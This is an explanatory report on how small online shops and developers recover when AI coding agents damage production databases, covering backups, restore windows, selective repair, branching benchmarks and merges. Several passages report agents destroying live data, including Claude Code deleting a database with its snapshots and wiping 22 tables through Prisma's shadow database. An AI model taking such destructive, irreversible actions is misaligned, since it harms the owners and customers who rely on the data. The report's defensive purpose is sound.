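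| Railway point-in-time archive | Survives, unless the agent also finds the archive's keys | Lost once the deletion of the project takes effect |
| Dump in a bucket in the same project | Survives, unless the agent also finds the bucket's keys | Probably lost with the project |
| Dump in an outside account | Survives | Survives, unless the agent also finds keys that allow deletion |
| Railway's disaster backup | Survives, but Railway refused to use it for a SQL mistake | Apparently survived at PocketOS, but only Railway can restore it |
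| Neon snapshot | Survives | Lost if the key can manage snapshots |
| Snowflake's undeletable backup | Survives | Survives, according to Snowflake |

### Backups of an empty database

A backup that survives may still fail to restore. In June 2026, mycal2 reported in *Postgres backup restore creates volume that never attaches, then is garbage-collected* that the production database behind a dental website had no rows left. Railway still had daily backups from 24 and 25 April, each about 1.1 GB and locked against deletion. Every attempt to restore one created a new volume that never attached to the database and vanished after about 20 minutes.

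Railway confirmed a fault in its restore process and, on 20 June, assured the customer that the data was safe. On 25 June it reported that the backups had never contained the rows, because something had emptied the database before the oldest backup was taken. The cause is unclear from the thread, and nobody in it mentions an agent.

The size of the backups had been misleading because Postgres at first only marks rows as deleted and reclaims the space later, so the files of an empty database can still take up a gigabyte. Since the deleted rows were still on the disk, Railway's staff could rebuild the records of nine dental practices, though not all of their photo galleries and opening hours.

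An agent could cause the same problem without touching a backup. Railway keeps daily backups for six days. If an agent empties a table that customers rarely open and nobody notices for a week, every remaining daily backup contains the empty table. Railway keeps weekly backups for 27 days and monthly backups for 89, but only for customers who turned them on before the accident.

Railway's guide recommends that customers regularly restore a dump to a scratch database and compare each table's row count with production. Here the check would have passed, because the tables would have been empty in both databases. It is safer to compare the restored tables with an outside record, such as the payment company's count of orders.

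## How much is still lost when a restore works

Even if the agent leaves a backup intact and the backup loads without an error, a full restore erases whatever the shop's customers have done since it was taken. The amount lost therefore depends largely on how long the damage went unnoticed.

### Forty orders an hour

Suppose the mug shop takes 40 orders an hour, day and night. At 14:00 a job that the agent wrote and the owner published rounds every price in the orders table down to a whole dollar, so an order for $18.75 now reads $18. The job was meant to correct a few badly entered prices. The shop keeps running, and new orders arrive with correct prices. At 16:30 the owner notices that the month's sales don't match the payment company's total.

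If he restores the whole database to 14:00, the prices come back, but he discards two and a half hours of trade, or 100 orders. If his only copy is a nightly backup from 02:00, he goes back 14.5 hours and discards 580 orders, of which 480 arrived before anything had gone wrong. The sum is the same in every case:

orders discarded = orders per hour × hours between the recovery point and the restore

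The shop has already taken payment for those orders but has no record of who is waiting for which mug. That leaves it worse off than if it had never made the sales.

Even a restore accurate to the second discards the orders placed since the error, which at the mug shop means 40 for every hour the owner took to notice. The rounding error in SaaStr's valuation calculator took three weeks to catch. After three weeks, a full restore would discard 20,160 of the mug shop's orders, and most owners would rather accept the wrong prices.

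### Copying back one column

The owner can avoid the trade-off by repairing only what the job damaged:

1. He opens a branch of the database as it stood at 13:59, while the live database keeps taking orders.
2. He exports the order numbers and prices from the branch and loads them into a temporary table, `old_prices`, in the live database.
3. He copies the old price into every order that the job rounded.
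4. He checks the new total against the payment company's figure and deletes the temporary table.

The third step takes one command:

`UPDATE orders SET price = old.price FROM old_prices AS old WHERE orders.id = old.id AND orders.price = floor(old.price);`

The 100 orders placed after 14:00 don't appear in `old_prices`, so the command doesn't change them. The last condition protects prices that someone has since changed for a good reason. If the owner agreed a discount on an old order at 15:10, its price no longer equals the old one rounded down, and the command skips it. An order arrives every 90 seconds on average, so one may have come in between 13:59 and 14:00, and the owner would have to look up its price himself.

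He also has to know that the damage happened at 14:00. Neon's *Restore with Time Travel, Autoscaling graphs, new navigation, Vercel improvements* (2024) presents read-only queries against past states as a way to find the time. If a single event did the damage, each query can halve the period left to search, so 14 queries are enough to find the right minute in seven days (10,080 minutes).

The same method works with the nightly backup, though less well. The owner loads the 02:00 copy into a separate database and takes the prices from there. He keeps all his orders, but the 480 placed between 02:00 and 14:00 still have rounded prices because they aren't in the copy.

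| Repair at 16:30 | Orders discarded | Orders with a wrong price |
|---|---|---|
| Restore everything to 14:00 | 100 | 0 |
| Restore everything to 02:00 | 580 | 0 |
| Copy prices from a 13:59 branch | 0 | About 1 |
| Copy prices from the 02:00 backup | 0 | 480 |

Neon recommends a version of this for damage that is discovered late. In its example, an agent miscategorized a batch of financial transactions ten days ago. Restoring production in place would erase ten days of user activity. The developer instead restores the old snapshot to a separate branch, reruns the agent there with a corrected prompt, and writes a script that copies the corrected transactions into today's database.

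Selective repair gets harder as the error spreads. If the shop calculated loyalty points or tax from the rounded prices at 15:00, those figures are wrong too, and they may be in tables the owner doesn't think to check. The repair also means running another script on live data, possibly one that the same agent wrote. The owner should try it first on a branch of the current database and count how many rows it changes. Selective repair loses the least data, but it is the hardest option for the customers these platforms are built for, so many of them will be tempted by a one-click restore that discards 100 orders.

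### Deletion is easier to notice

Now suppose the agent drops the whole orders table at 14:00. The shop can't save an order, so complaints arrive within minutes. If the owner restores the table to 13:59 and reopens at 14:30, he loses at most one saved order. He also misses about 20 orders during the half hour of downtime, though some of those customers will come back. If the restore takes four hours, he misses about 160 orders.

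If the owner responds to both errors with a full restore, he therefore loses more from the less noticeable one. He loses about 20 sales from the dropped table and 100 paid orders from the rounded prices.

Data can be recovered even after a total deletion if someone holds a recent copy. Alexey Grigorev, who runs a site called AI Shipping Labs, lost 2.5 years of records and their snapshots when Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, deleted them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots*. Amazon, which hosted the database, helped him restore it in about a day.

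Recovery was less complete after a deletion in July 2026, even though the developer learned of it within minutes. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* dates the deletion to 28 July and reproduces the opening of the developer's Reddit post. The developer, who posts as Alone_Ad_3375, wrote that they tried Claude Code after hearing a lot about it, and that it wiped the entire database "within 10 mins". Weaker models had worked on the same project, the developer added, and "never wiped my database".

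The agent used Claude Opus 5 and had direct access to a live Supabase database. The developer was reworking the site's comparison pages and had let the agent run commands and fix schema problems by itself, according to a report on a Russian security news site, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026).

The agent erased the data by running `prisma migrate diff`, a command that compares two versions of a database's schema. Prisma, a widely used tool for managing database structure, can work out what a project's migrations produce by replaying them all in a disposable *shadow database*. It empties that database at the start of every run without asking, as Will Madden of Prisma explains in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (2026). Prisma usually creates the shadow database itself, but many hosting companies don't allow that,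 so the developer has to supply a connection string for one. The agent supplied the live database's string, and Prisma emptied all 22 tables and began rebuilding them from an outdated folder of migrations.

According to Antipov, almost 130 entries about software tools disappeared, along with 21 comparison setups, the users, their reviews and their likes. The tables for blog posts and API keys vanished because the old migrations had never included them. The developer recovered most of the content from backups and from data that survived elsewhere, but had to rebuild and refill the site. Antipov calls the backups only a partial rescue. Nobody has published a count of what was recovered or explained why the backups fell short.

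This was a personal project, and a developer can rewrite a description of a software tool, but a visitor's review may exist only in the database. It is unclear whether the reviews came back.

Madden argues that such accidents are more the fault of tools than of agents, and that warnings don't stop an agent that is trying to get a command to finish without an error. Prisma's older documentation warned developers not to use the same connection string for the main and shadow databases. The latest version has no shadow database and no reset command. Prisma has an obvious interest in Madden's argument, since its own tool emptied the database, but removing the command protects users better than a warning in the manual.

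### How far back each platform reaches

Selective repair needs a copy from before the damage, and platforms keep copies for different lengths of time. The table is based on the companies' documentation as of autumn 2026.

| Service and plan | Restore to any moment within | Daily copies |
|---|---|---|
| Replit Core | 7 days | Once the owner turns them on |
| Replit Pro and Teams | 28 days | Once the owner turns them on |
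| Neon Free | 6 hours, and at most 1 GB of changes | One manual snapshot only |
| Neon Launch | 1 day, or up to 7 if the owner raises it | Scheduled snapshots, for up to 35 days |
| Neon Scale | 1 day, or up to 30 if the owner raises it | Scheduled snapshots, for up to 35 days |
| Supabase Pro | 7 to 28 days, as a paid extra | 7 days |
| Supabase Team | 7 to 28 days, as a paid extra | 14 days |
| Supabase Enterprise | 7 to 28 days, as a paid extra | Up to 30 days |
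| Lovable | No window in its migration guide | No schedule in its migration guide |

How far back an owner can restore depends on the default setting as well as the plan's limit. Neon's *History window* recommends seven days for production because errors may go unnoticed for several days, yet a new project on a paid plan starts with one. An owner who never changes the setting can't undo damage from two days ago, even though the pricing page lists "up to 7 days". On the free plan, a bad update may itself use up the 1 GB history allowance, because Postgres writes a new version of every row it changes. Rounding the prices in a large table, for example, uses a lot of the allowance.

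Replit introduced scheduled backups of production databases on 4 September (*What's new*, 2026). They create one restore point a day. The owner turns them on by choosing how long to keep them, up to a limit set by the plan. The point-in-time restore window also depends on the plan, and a customer who moves from Pro to Core loses three weeks of history because the window shrinks to seven days.

Supabase's daily backup suits a project that can tolerate losing up to 24 hours of data, according to Supabase's *Database Backups*. Its point-in-time add-on reduces the maximum loss to two minutes of data, which is one or two mug orders. The add-on costs $100 a month for seven days of history and $400 for 28, whatever the size of the database. Neon charges by volume, so seven days of history there would cost $100 a month only if a shop wrote around 70 GB of changes a day. A small shop on Supabase is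 therefore likely to stay with the daily backup and risk losing 580 orders.

Supabase also takes the project offline during a restore, and larger databases stay offline longer. A customer who wants to repair one column can avoid this downtime in two ways. On the Pro and Team plans, databases up to 15 GB are normally backed up as a file that the owner can download and load elsewhere. Customers with the point-in-time add-on have no such file but can restore into a new project, which Supabase bills separately. Supabase also backs up free projects daily but advises their owners to export the data regularly.

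Lovable, another AI app builder, has moved in the opposite direction from Replit. On 5 October 2026 it retired a beta feature that gave projects separate Test and Live databases, and every project now uses a single database, according to Lovable's *Migration guide*. Users building an application see the same data that the published version uses. Lovable offered to restore retired Test databases until 4 November, but the guide gives no general restore window for the remaining database.

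Lovable instead limits how its agent may change the database structure. By default, it refuses to drop or rename a column or change its type. It adds a new column, copies the data across and leaves the old one in place. If the agent had decided to store prices as whole dollars, the original column would still hold the cents, and the owner could repair the damage without a backup. But this rule covers only structural changes. A job that rounds the prices in the existing column leaves no copy of the original values, and deleting rows in Lovable's database view can't be undone.

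Netlify, a web hosting company, also makes a backup when a customer publishes. According to Netlify's *Backup and recovery*, the Pro plan keeps these backups for the last ten releases, which cover one day for a customer who publishes ten times a day. The free plan keeps only the latest, so an owner who publishes a fix for a fault could replace the last copy from before the damage. The owner would then depend on the scheduled backups, which Netlify keeps for three days.

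### After the window closes

Once the restore window has moved past an error, every state the platform can return to contains it. Neon removes older history automatically, so raising the limit afterwards doesn't bring any back. An owner on Replit's Core plan who finds the rounded prices on day eight can restore to day one, when the prices were already wrong. An owner on Pro who finds an error after three weeks, as with SaaStr's calculator, would have only one week left to start the repair.

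The remaining sources are an older dump, a snapshot someone took by hand before the change, and records kept by other companies. The payment company's records show what each customer paid, which is enough to rebuild the prices, but they probably don't include the gift notes.

The restore window keeps moving while the owner investigates. If he finds the damage on day six of a seven-day window, he should immediately open a branch from before the damage and work out the details later. Otherwise, the last undamaged copy could expire during a weekend of research.

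### Old data under new code

A restore can also leave the database and the application mismatched. On Replit, restoring the production database doesn't change the published code. The mismatch is usually obvious. If the owner publishes a version that renames the "price" column to "unit_price" and then restores the database to the day before that change, the code queries a column that doesn't exist, and the order pages fail.

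A mismatch between the code and the restored data is harder to spot when the columns are the same but their meaning has changed. Suppose that on Monday the owner publishes a version that stores prices in cents, with a script that multiplies every old price by 100. On Wednesday, after an unrelated accident, he restores Sunday's data. The new code divides each price by 100 before showing it, so an order for $18.75 appears as 19 cents. Because the restore itself worked, the error can go unnoticed for weeks.

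Replit's remedy is to roll the code back as well, to the checkpoint that was live at the restored moment. That may be several checkpoints older than the last one created before that moment, because the agent creates checkpoints as it works and the owner publishes only some of them.

A similar problem can arise in development, because a rollback on Replit includes the database only if the user selects that option. If the owner whose agent dropped the gift-note column rolls back the code but overlooks the option, the old form returns while the development table still lacks the column. The next time he publishes, Replit compares the two databases and proposes dropping the column from the live one, just as the application starts using it again.

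Replit had some reason to choose this default. When every rollback included the database, as in July 2025, someone who only wanted to undo a bad page design could also lose test data. The new default protects the data from a careless rollback but leaves the user to keep the code and database consistent with each other.

DBOS, a company that hosts applications built on Postgres, lets customers restore the version of an application that was running at a chosen moment along with its data, according to the company's *Database Application Disaster Recovery Made Easy*.

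Files can also be missing after a restore. Supabase's database backups list the files an application has stored, such as product photographs, but don't include the files themselves. If an agent deletes the photographs, restoring the database brings back their entries in the list but not the photographs.

### Emails, payments and PocketOS's missing customers

A restore can't undo anything outside the platform's own systems. An email an agent sent stays in the customer's inbox, and a card payment stays on the statement. Even StateFork, the Columbia University work on saving an agent's whole computing environment, can restore only what is inside that environment.

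PocketOS ran into this while it was working from its three-month-old backup, before Railway recovered the rest. Customers who had signed up since the backup were missing from the database, but Stripe, which handled their payments, kept billing them. Crane expected the reconciliation to take weeks. The full recovery presumably shortened that work but also added some, since any bookings entered over the weekend were in the old copy and not in the recovered one.

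The outside records also kept PocketOS's clients going. Crane spent the Saturday helping the rental firms reconstruct bookings from Stripe payment histories, calendar entries and confirmation emails. Those records survived because the agent's token didn't give access to them.

When an outside effect can't be erased, the usual remedy is a *compensating action*, a new step that offsets it. Database researchers have used the idea since the 1980s for long processes that can't run as a single all-or-nothing change. They split the process into steps and pair each with one that counters it. If a later step fails, the system runs the counter-steps in reverse order. At the mug shop, an order might charge the card, reserve a mug and send a confirmation. To cancel it, the system sends a correction, releases the mug and refunds the card.

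Compensation rarely puts everything back as it was:

| What the agent did | Compensating action | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Charged a card twice | Refund one charge | The customer goes without the money for some days |
| Shipped a mug to the wrong address | Send another and ask for the first one back | Postage, and perhaps the mug |
| Emailed 500 customers a price of $1 | Send a correction | Orders at $1 that the shop may have to honor |
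| Sent customers' addresses to a stranger | None | The stranger has the addresses |

Compensation also requires a record of what happened, which a full restore can destroy. When the owner of the mug shop restores the database to 14:00, he deletes the rows that show which 100 customers paid after that, and he needs those rows to ship the mugs or refund the money. On Neon, he can copy them from the branch that holds the pre-restore state. On a platform that keeps no such branch, he should export the damaged database before restoring.

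### Doing it twice

A restored database also has no record of what the application did after the recovery point. Say the shop sells a monthly mug subscription. At 15:00 a scheduled job charges 60 subscribers and marks each one as paid. At 16:30 the owner restores the database to 14:00, and the marks disappear. The next time the job runs, it finds 60 subscribers not marked as paid and charges them again.

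An idempotency key, which lets the payment company recognize a repeated request, can prevent a second charge after a restore, but only if the application can produce the same key again. A random key stored in the database disappears with the restore. A key built from the subscriber's number and the month is the same each time, so the payment company can reject the second charge if it still has a record of the first. The owner should also pause scheduled jobs before a restore and check them before turning them back on.

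Restoring into a separate copy is still risky. The restored Supabase project includes the original's database extensions, some of which run scheduled jobs or send requests to other services. Supabase tells customers to disable these once the copy is complete. Until they do, both databases may, for example, send the same reminders to the same people.

DBOS handles unfinished work more cautiously. When a customer redeploys an application on a restored database, DBOS moves unfinished processes into a separate queue so they don't automatically repeat operations that had already finished. Someone still has to decide what to do with each process.

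The problem also affects attempts to undo an agent's decisions. In a demonstration in Neon's guide, an agent adds a user called Charlie to a table, then asks for approval to drop the table. The program saves the agent's memory and takes a snapshot of the database before approving the request. To recover, it restores the snapshot, reloads the memory, rejects the request and lets the agent continue. Charlie is back in the table, and the agent lists the users instead of deleting them.

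The recovery is clean because the demonstration agent acts only inside the database. If it also had a tool for sending email and wrote to Charlie after the snapshot, a replay could send him the same message again. Neon recommends replaying old runs on an isolated branch, but that doesn't prevent this because the branch isolates only the data. A replayed agent that still has the live email and payment keys would act on real customers using ten-day-old records, so the developer has to replace those keys with test versions first.

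Stopping an action outside the database is often easier than compensating for it later. The Neon demonstration pauses for approval before dropping a table, and a developer could require the same approval before a refund or a mailing to every customer. A shop could also hold outgoing campaigns for an hour, much as Railway holds a deleted volume for 48 hours. The delay helps only if someone checks the queue during that hour, and it doesn't suit checkout payments, which customers expect to go through at once.

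## Whether every agent can have its own branch

Even a successful restore can lose some of a shop's orders, so it is better for an agent to make its mistakes on a copy of the database. Copy-on-write branches take so little time and storage to create that a platform can give one to every agent. Two or three agents can already work this way without much trouble. Problems start when hundreds of branches are open at once, or when two agents' changes have to go into the same live tables.

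### A branch for each attempt

Ang, Durand and colleagues (2026), in *BranchBench*, give the example of an agent that adds loyalty tiers to a table of customers. At the mug shop it might go like this:

1. The agent creates a branch of the production database called "tiers" and adds an empty tier column there.
2. It creates a branch of "tiers" called "attempt-a" and fills the column according to what each customer has spent.
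3. Its test queries put almost every customer in the lowest tier, because the thresholds are too high.
4. It abandons "attempt-a", creates "attempt-b" from "tiers", and fills the column using new thresholds.
5. The tests pass, so the change on "attempt-b" goes into the main database and the agent deletes the branches.

The agent abandoned a bad result, so nobody had to restore anything, and customers kept ordering from the live database throughout.

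According to Neon's *Build versioning / checkpoints for your agent*, platforms often give each user or application its own Neon project and keep several branches inside it. Idle databases use no computing time, so some platforms can manage millions of projects.

### Twenty times as many branches

*Supporting Our AI Overlords* (Liu, Ponnapalli and colleagues, 2025), a University of California, Berkeley paper on redesigning databases for agents, reports that agents at Neon created 20 times more branches and made 50 times more rollbacks than humans.

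The claim is a single sentence that gives no method, sample or period. Liu and colleagues don't explain whether they compared one agent with one person or all agents with all people, and a total could rise just because more agents had started using Neon. They also don't define "rollback", which in a database can mean anything from cancelling one unfinished change to restoring everything. Ion Stoica and Matei Zaharia, two of Liu's co-authors, co-founded Databricks, which bought Neon in 2025, so they have an interest in the subject and a likely source for the data. The direction of the difference is easy to believe, but the numbers are too vague for planning.

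If both figures have the same basis, agents made about 2.5 times as many rollbacks per branch as people did. That would fit a pattern of trial and error, which seems to help agents. When Liu and colleagues gave language models more attempts at turning questions into database queries, the success rate rose by between 14% and 70%. The attempts were also repetitive, and across 50 tries at the same question, distinct pieces of work often made up less than 10–20% of the total. The tests only involved reading data, but agents that change data probably repeat themselves too, which is why sharing unchanged data between branches saves so much.

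### What BranchBench measured

Several databases now offer branching. Ang and colleagues at Columbia University built BranchBench to test whether these databases can keep up with agents. In each step of the benchmark, a simulated agent creates a branch, changes the schema or data, and runs queries to judge the result. In some workflows it then deletes the branch. All the branches descend from one database of customers, orders and stock, which nobody else uses during the test.

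The researchers tested Neon, as well as Dolt, a database that tracks its history much as Git tracks the history of code. They also tested Xata and TigerData, which copy blocks of storage underneath Postgres, and two methods built into Postgres. One clones the database's files, and the other uses savepoints, which let a program undo part of an unfinished transaction (a group of changes that take effect together or not at all).

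They measured the total time, the share of it spent managing branches, the extra storage, and the speed of each kind of operation. Each workflow had two hours to finish. No system completed all five, and Neon and Dolt came closest to covering the full range:

| Workflow | What the agents do | Steps | Neon finished | Dolt finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software development | Add a column, fill it and run tests | 100 | 25 | All |
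| Failure reproduction | Replay past changes to find the one that caused an error | 10 | All | All |
| Data cleaning | Try different repairs for missing or suspicious values | 200 | 26 | All |
| Tree search | Assign orders to warehouses, following up the most promising choices | 1,000 | 33 | 170 |
| Simulation | Play out 1,000 possible futures for the stock | 1,000 | 348 | Unknown, as it didn't stop cleanly |

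Neon's cloud service allowed at most 20 live branches at once because each has its own compute. The benchmark's requests for more failed, and those steps were lost. Queries ran quickly, and total read throughput grew almost in proportion to the number of branches, up to that limit.

Dolt runs every branch on one server. It creates branches about 25 times faster than Neon and switches between them about 1,500 times faster. But its reads slowed as branches and changes accumulated, and in the worst case took 4,000 times as long as Neon's. When several branches were read at once, total read throughput stopped rising at four branches.

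Plain Postgres, using either savepoints or file cloning, completed the simulation that Neon and Dolt failed. Both methods could handle it because that workflow discards each branch as soon as it has a result, but neither could run the workflows that keep several alternatives open for comparison. TigerData completed only failure reproduction because its branch creation was slow and its request limits were undocumented. Xata disabled the researchers' access partway through, so its failures are weak evidence about its design.

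Storage use depended on the kind of change. In the software development workload, Neon used 4.0 GB of extra space, 43 times Dolt's 93 MB, although Neon had finished only a quarter of the steps. Neon probably used more because filling the new column rewrites the whole table, so the branch soon shares little of it with its parent. Dolt used more space in failure reproduction, because it keeps the history of deleted branches, and in data cleaning, where it wrote a default value into every row. Ang and colleagues caution that Neon's storage figures are good only for rough comparison, because Neon starts reporting 15 minutes into a run and then updates once an hour.

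The test also compared Neon's hosted service, reached over a network, with a copy of Dolt on the researchers' own server. The researchers based the workflows on their forecast of what agents will do, not on recorded sessions. A mug shop with three agents has far fewer than 20 live branches, but a platform that lets one agent try 30 designs at once would hit the limit on its first request.

In *Git4Data*, Gou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) claim to have removed much of this obstacle. Most of them work for MatrixOrigin, whose MatrixOne database includes the branching system they describe. MatrixOne copied a 100 GB table in 0.2 seconds. On four of the BranchBench workflows it ran 8 to 18 times faster than Dolt, and it finished a simulation with 1,000 agents in 400 seconds, while Dolt hadn't finished after two hours. These are a vendor's tests of its own product, and they left out Neon and cut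 the tree search from 1,000 steps to 100. The paper's most useful finding is that once creating a branch takes almost no resources, the shared processors and disks become the bottleneck when many agents query their branches at the same time.

### Files and running programs

Separate database branches don't fully isolate agents that share the same files. Suppose two agents work in the same copy of the mug shop's code, each with its own branch. One writes its connection string into the shared settings file. The other then runs a migration, which reads that file and changes the first agent's branch.

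Ang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Data Environments*, call database branching "necessary but not sufficient". In their example, an agent loads data into a running Python program, reads the database's schema, and tries out alternative schemas. If the agent branches only the database, Python still holds the old schema in memory. If it branches only Python, the copies share one database, so their experiments mix. A correct branch has to cover everything the session depends on.

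Copying a whole machine would give each agent its own branch, but slowly. A prototype called Checkpoint-lite saves only what has changed. In preliminary tests, it saved files in 66 milliseconds regardless of their size, while a container (a packaged environment for running software) took 11.21 seconds for 2 GB. Saving 1 GB of files and memory together took 1.46 seconds, compared with 8.84 seconds for an existing tool.

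*Fork, Explore, Commit* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes BranchFS, which gives each agent its own view of a project's files. It uses copy-on-write for whole files and creates a branch in under 0.35 milliseconds. The paper also proposes an addition to Linux that would stop programs on one branch from interfering with those on another.

A copy that leaves out part of an agent's state can mislead the agent. DAPLab compared several methods on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks for agents. Running an agent 20 times from a clean start and keeping the best attempt took more than two hours and solved under 30% of the tasks. A tool that saved files, running programs and the terminal session let an agent search from useful midpoints, and it matched that result in under ten minutes. A method that saved files and memory but lost the terminal session did worse than one that saved only files,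 partly because it was slow and partly because the missing session confused the agent. DAPLab built the fastest tool in this comparison, but it is plausible that incomplete copies cause similar problems with databases. If an agent's database is restored to an earlier state but its running programs are not, the agent is likely to draw false conclusions.

### Why merging is harder than branching

A new branch is identical to the original, so creating one requires no decisions. To merge it back, someone or something must decide what the combined database should contain, and by then the original has usually changed. Suppose an agent branches the mug shop's database at noon and finishes at 14:00. If the owner then replaces the production database with the branch, he loses the 80 orders that arrived in between, as he would with a full restore.

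A *three-way merge* avoids this by comparing both versions with their common starting point. If only one side has changed a row since noon, that change stands. If both sides have changed it in different ways, there may be a conflict. Take order 512, which two agents edit on separate branches:

| Version of order 512 | Address | Status |
|---|---|---|
| At noon, when both agents branch | 12 Mill Rd | paid |
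| On the address agent's branch | 12 Mill Road, York | paid |
| On the shipping agent's branch | 12 Mill Rd | shipped |

Git4Data compares whole rows, so it reports a conflict here. Dolt's maker, DoltHub, explains in *Conflicts* that Dolt compares individual cells, so Dolt would produce an order shipped to 12 Mill Road, York. If both agents had changed the address, Dolt would report a conflict too.

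A merge without conflicts can still be wrong. Say the shop has ten blue mugs left. One agent reserves six for order 520 and another reserves six for order 521. The agents edited different rows, so the merge goes through, and the shop has promised twelve mugs. Gou and colleagues list this kind of joint violation as an unsolved problem. Dolt won't commit a merge that breaks a foreign key (a rule that a row in one table must match a row in another), but no tool can enforce a rule that isn't in the schema.

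Changes to the schema cause more trouble. If one agent renames the gift_note column to "message" while another fills gift_note with the shop's standard greeting on orders that have no note, the new greetings belong to a column that doesn't exist on the first agent's branch. As on Replit, the software may not recognize the rename. If the agents' scripts run one after the other on the live database, the script that adds the greetings has to run first, because it produces an error once the column has been renamed.

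DoltHub's *What Should Happen when there is a Schema Conflict?* (2024) explains why software can't resolve such conflicts alone. In its example, a table stores two weights, 1 and 2, as whole numbers. One branch changes them to text, "1 pounds" and "2 stones", and the other changes them to decimals, 1.1 and 2.1. A person might sensibly keep the text with the new numbers, keep the decimals and drop the units, or put the units in a separate column. The rows can't be merged until someone chooses, because the choice determines the table's schema. At the time, Dolt users had to abort the merge, reconcile the two schemas by hand and start again. Git4Data also requires compatible schemas.

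With more agents, each merge also makes more branches out of date. If ten agents branch at noon and one merges at 13:00, the other nine have tested their work against an old version of the database. Liu and colleagues note that agents' branches must eventually be reconciled with each other as well as with the main database. An agent can do this by moving its branch onto the latest version and testing again. *Zeta-Lite* (Zhang, 2026) describes an early preview of a database that runs in a web browser and has a single command for this move, called a rebase.

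### Replay, race or merge

The simplest way to bring an agent's work into the main database is to replay it. The agent tests a migration on a branch, and the platform runs the same script on the live database. Gou and colleagues write that Neon, Supabase and Snowflake can't merge branches, so their customers need some version of this. Replit's publish step applies schema changes similarly. According to Zhang, PlanetScale, which hosts MySQL databases, builds its branching around deploying schema changes.

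Replaying works well for changes that follow a rule. A script that calculates loyalty tiers will also cover customers who signed up after the agent created its branch, whereas a merge would leave their tiers empty. Replaying works less well for judgment calls, because an agent that corrected 400 mistyped addresses one by one may correct them differently when it repeats the work on the live table. The platform should instead save the 400 corrections and write a script that applies each one only if the live address hasn't changed since.

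Another option is to keep only the changes from the first agent to succeed. BranchFS freezes the original while branches exist, applies the first successful branch, and invalidates the rest. This works well when five agents try to fix the same bug, because only one fix is needed. A platform can't do this directly with a live database, because freezing the original would stop the app from saving new data. But it could run several agents on separate branches and replay only the first successful agent's migration on the live database.

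When agents are doing different jobs, the slower one can redo its work starting from the faster one's result. In an experiment in *S-Bus* (2026), a paper on coordinating several agents, this method caught all 45 conflicts, and every retry succeeded. Asking a language model to merge the conflicting changes took nearly twice as long. When the model merged the same conflict twice, the two results shared less than 60% of their words in two-thirds of cases. The experiment used one small model and notes in ordinary language, so some of that variation may be harmless rewording, but variation in a shop's prices would be an error.

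Dolt and MatrixOne offer true merging. When a row conflicts, Git4Data can abort the merge, keep the main database's version, or accept the branch's. Dolt has similar automatic options and also lets users edit the result by hand. Users can now list the conflicts before merging, according to DoltHub's *Previewing Merge Conflicts* (2025). Always accepting the branch's version is dangerous on a live database. If a customer corrects her address at 13:30 and the agent overwrites it with an older guess when it merges at 14:00, the parcel goes to the wrong place. Aborting is safer, although someone then has to look at the conflict.

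The evidence that TigerData and Xata support merging is mixed. Ang and colleagues list merging as a feature of both in a table, but also write that only Dolt provides it as a full feature.

| Method | Where it exists | Result if two agents change the same cell | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay a migration | Neon, by running the script again; Replit and PlanetScale, for schema changes | The later script may overwrite the earlier one | Changes that follow a rule |
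| First finisher wins | BranchFS, for files | The slower agent's work is invalid | Rival attempts at one task |
| Merge rows or cells | MatrixOne by row, Dolt by cell | A conflict to resolve | Individual corrections |

### Customers' data on every branch

A branch protects live data from an agent's changes but doesn't keep that data private. Neon copies the parent database's data along with its schema, so a branch of a production database contains every customer's name, address and order history. When an agent queries the branch, the results go to the company that runs its language model and may also end up in logs.

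A *masked branch* replaces personal details with invented ones. Neon's *Data anonymization* describes a beta feature that copies the real data, then applies rules set for particular columns, such as replacing each email address with a random one. Nobody can connect to the branch while the masking runs. Neon's *Create anonymized branch* documents an API command that creates the branch and accepts the rules in one request, so a platform can mask the data automatically. The platform should give the agent the connection string only after the masking has finished. Neon uses an open-source extension, PostgreSQL Anonymizer, which Google's and Microsoft's database services also offer, according to PostgreSQL.

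Masking rules cover only the columns someone has listed. The mug shop's owner might mask names, emails and addresses but forget the gift notes, one of which reads "Happy 40th, Anna, from everyone at number 12". Masking can also violate schema constraints, for example by giving two customers the same invented email when the table requires unique ones. Neon provides a function for that case.

Masking also limits how the agent's work can return to the main database. A three-way merge would treat each fake email as a change made on the branch. If the customer hadn't changed their real email since the branch was created, the merge would overwrite it with the fake one without reporting a conflict. An agent on a masked branch should therefore return only a migration script. Masked tables also share much less storage with the main database, because masking rewrites their rows.

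A *schema-only branch* copies the tables, columns and rules but no rows. It is the safest choice for privacy, and the agent fills it with invented orders. As with Replit's test data, invented orders are too tidy to reveal every failure, so the platform still needs a trial on a branch of production. Software can run that trial and return only an error message, without showing the agent any rows. The message still needs careful handling, since it may include a customer's email address.

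### Branches that nobody deletes

When a person creates a masked branch in Neon's web console, Neon deletes it after one day by default. A branch created through the API has no expiry date unless the request sets one. Agents and platforms use the API, so the branches most likely to pile up have no default expiry.

An idle branch still takes up storage. If an agent creates ten branches a day and rewrites 1 GB of data on each, it leaves behind 300 GB in a month, 30 times the size of a 10 GB database. Old branches also prevent the system from discarding the history they depend on. Named snapshots in MatrixOne have the same effect. Gou and colleagues consider the balance between keeping an audit trail and limiting storage an open problem.

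Forgotten branches are also a privacy problem. If a customer asks the mug shop to erase her data, the owner can delete it from the live database, but her address remains on every old unmasked branch, and he may not know how many there are.

An agent could delete its own branch when it finishes, but the key it would need is as risky as one that can delete snapshots. It is safer for the platform to set an expiry date when it creates each branch.
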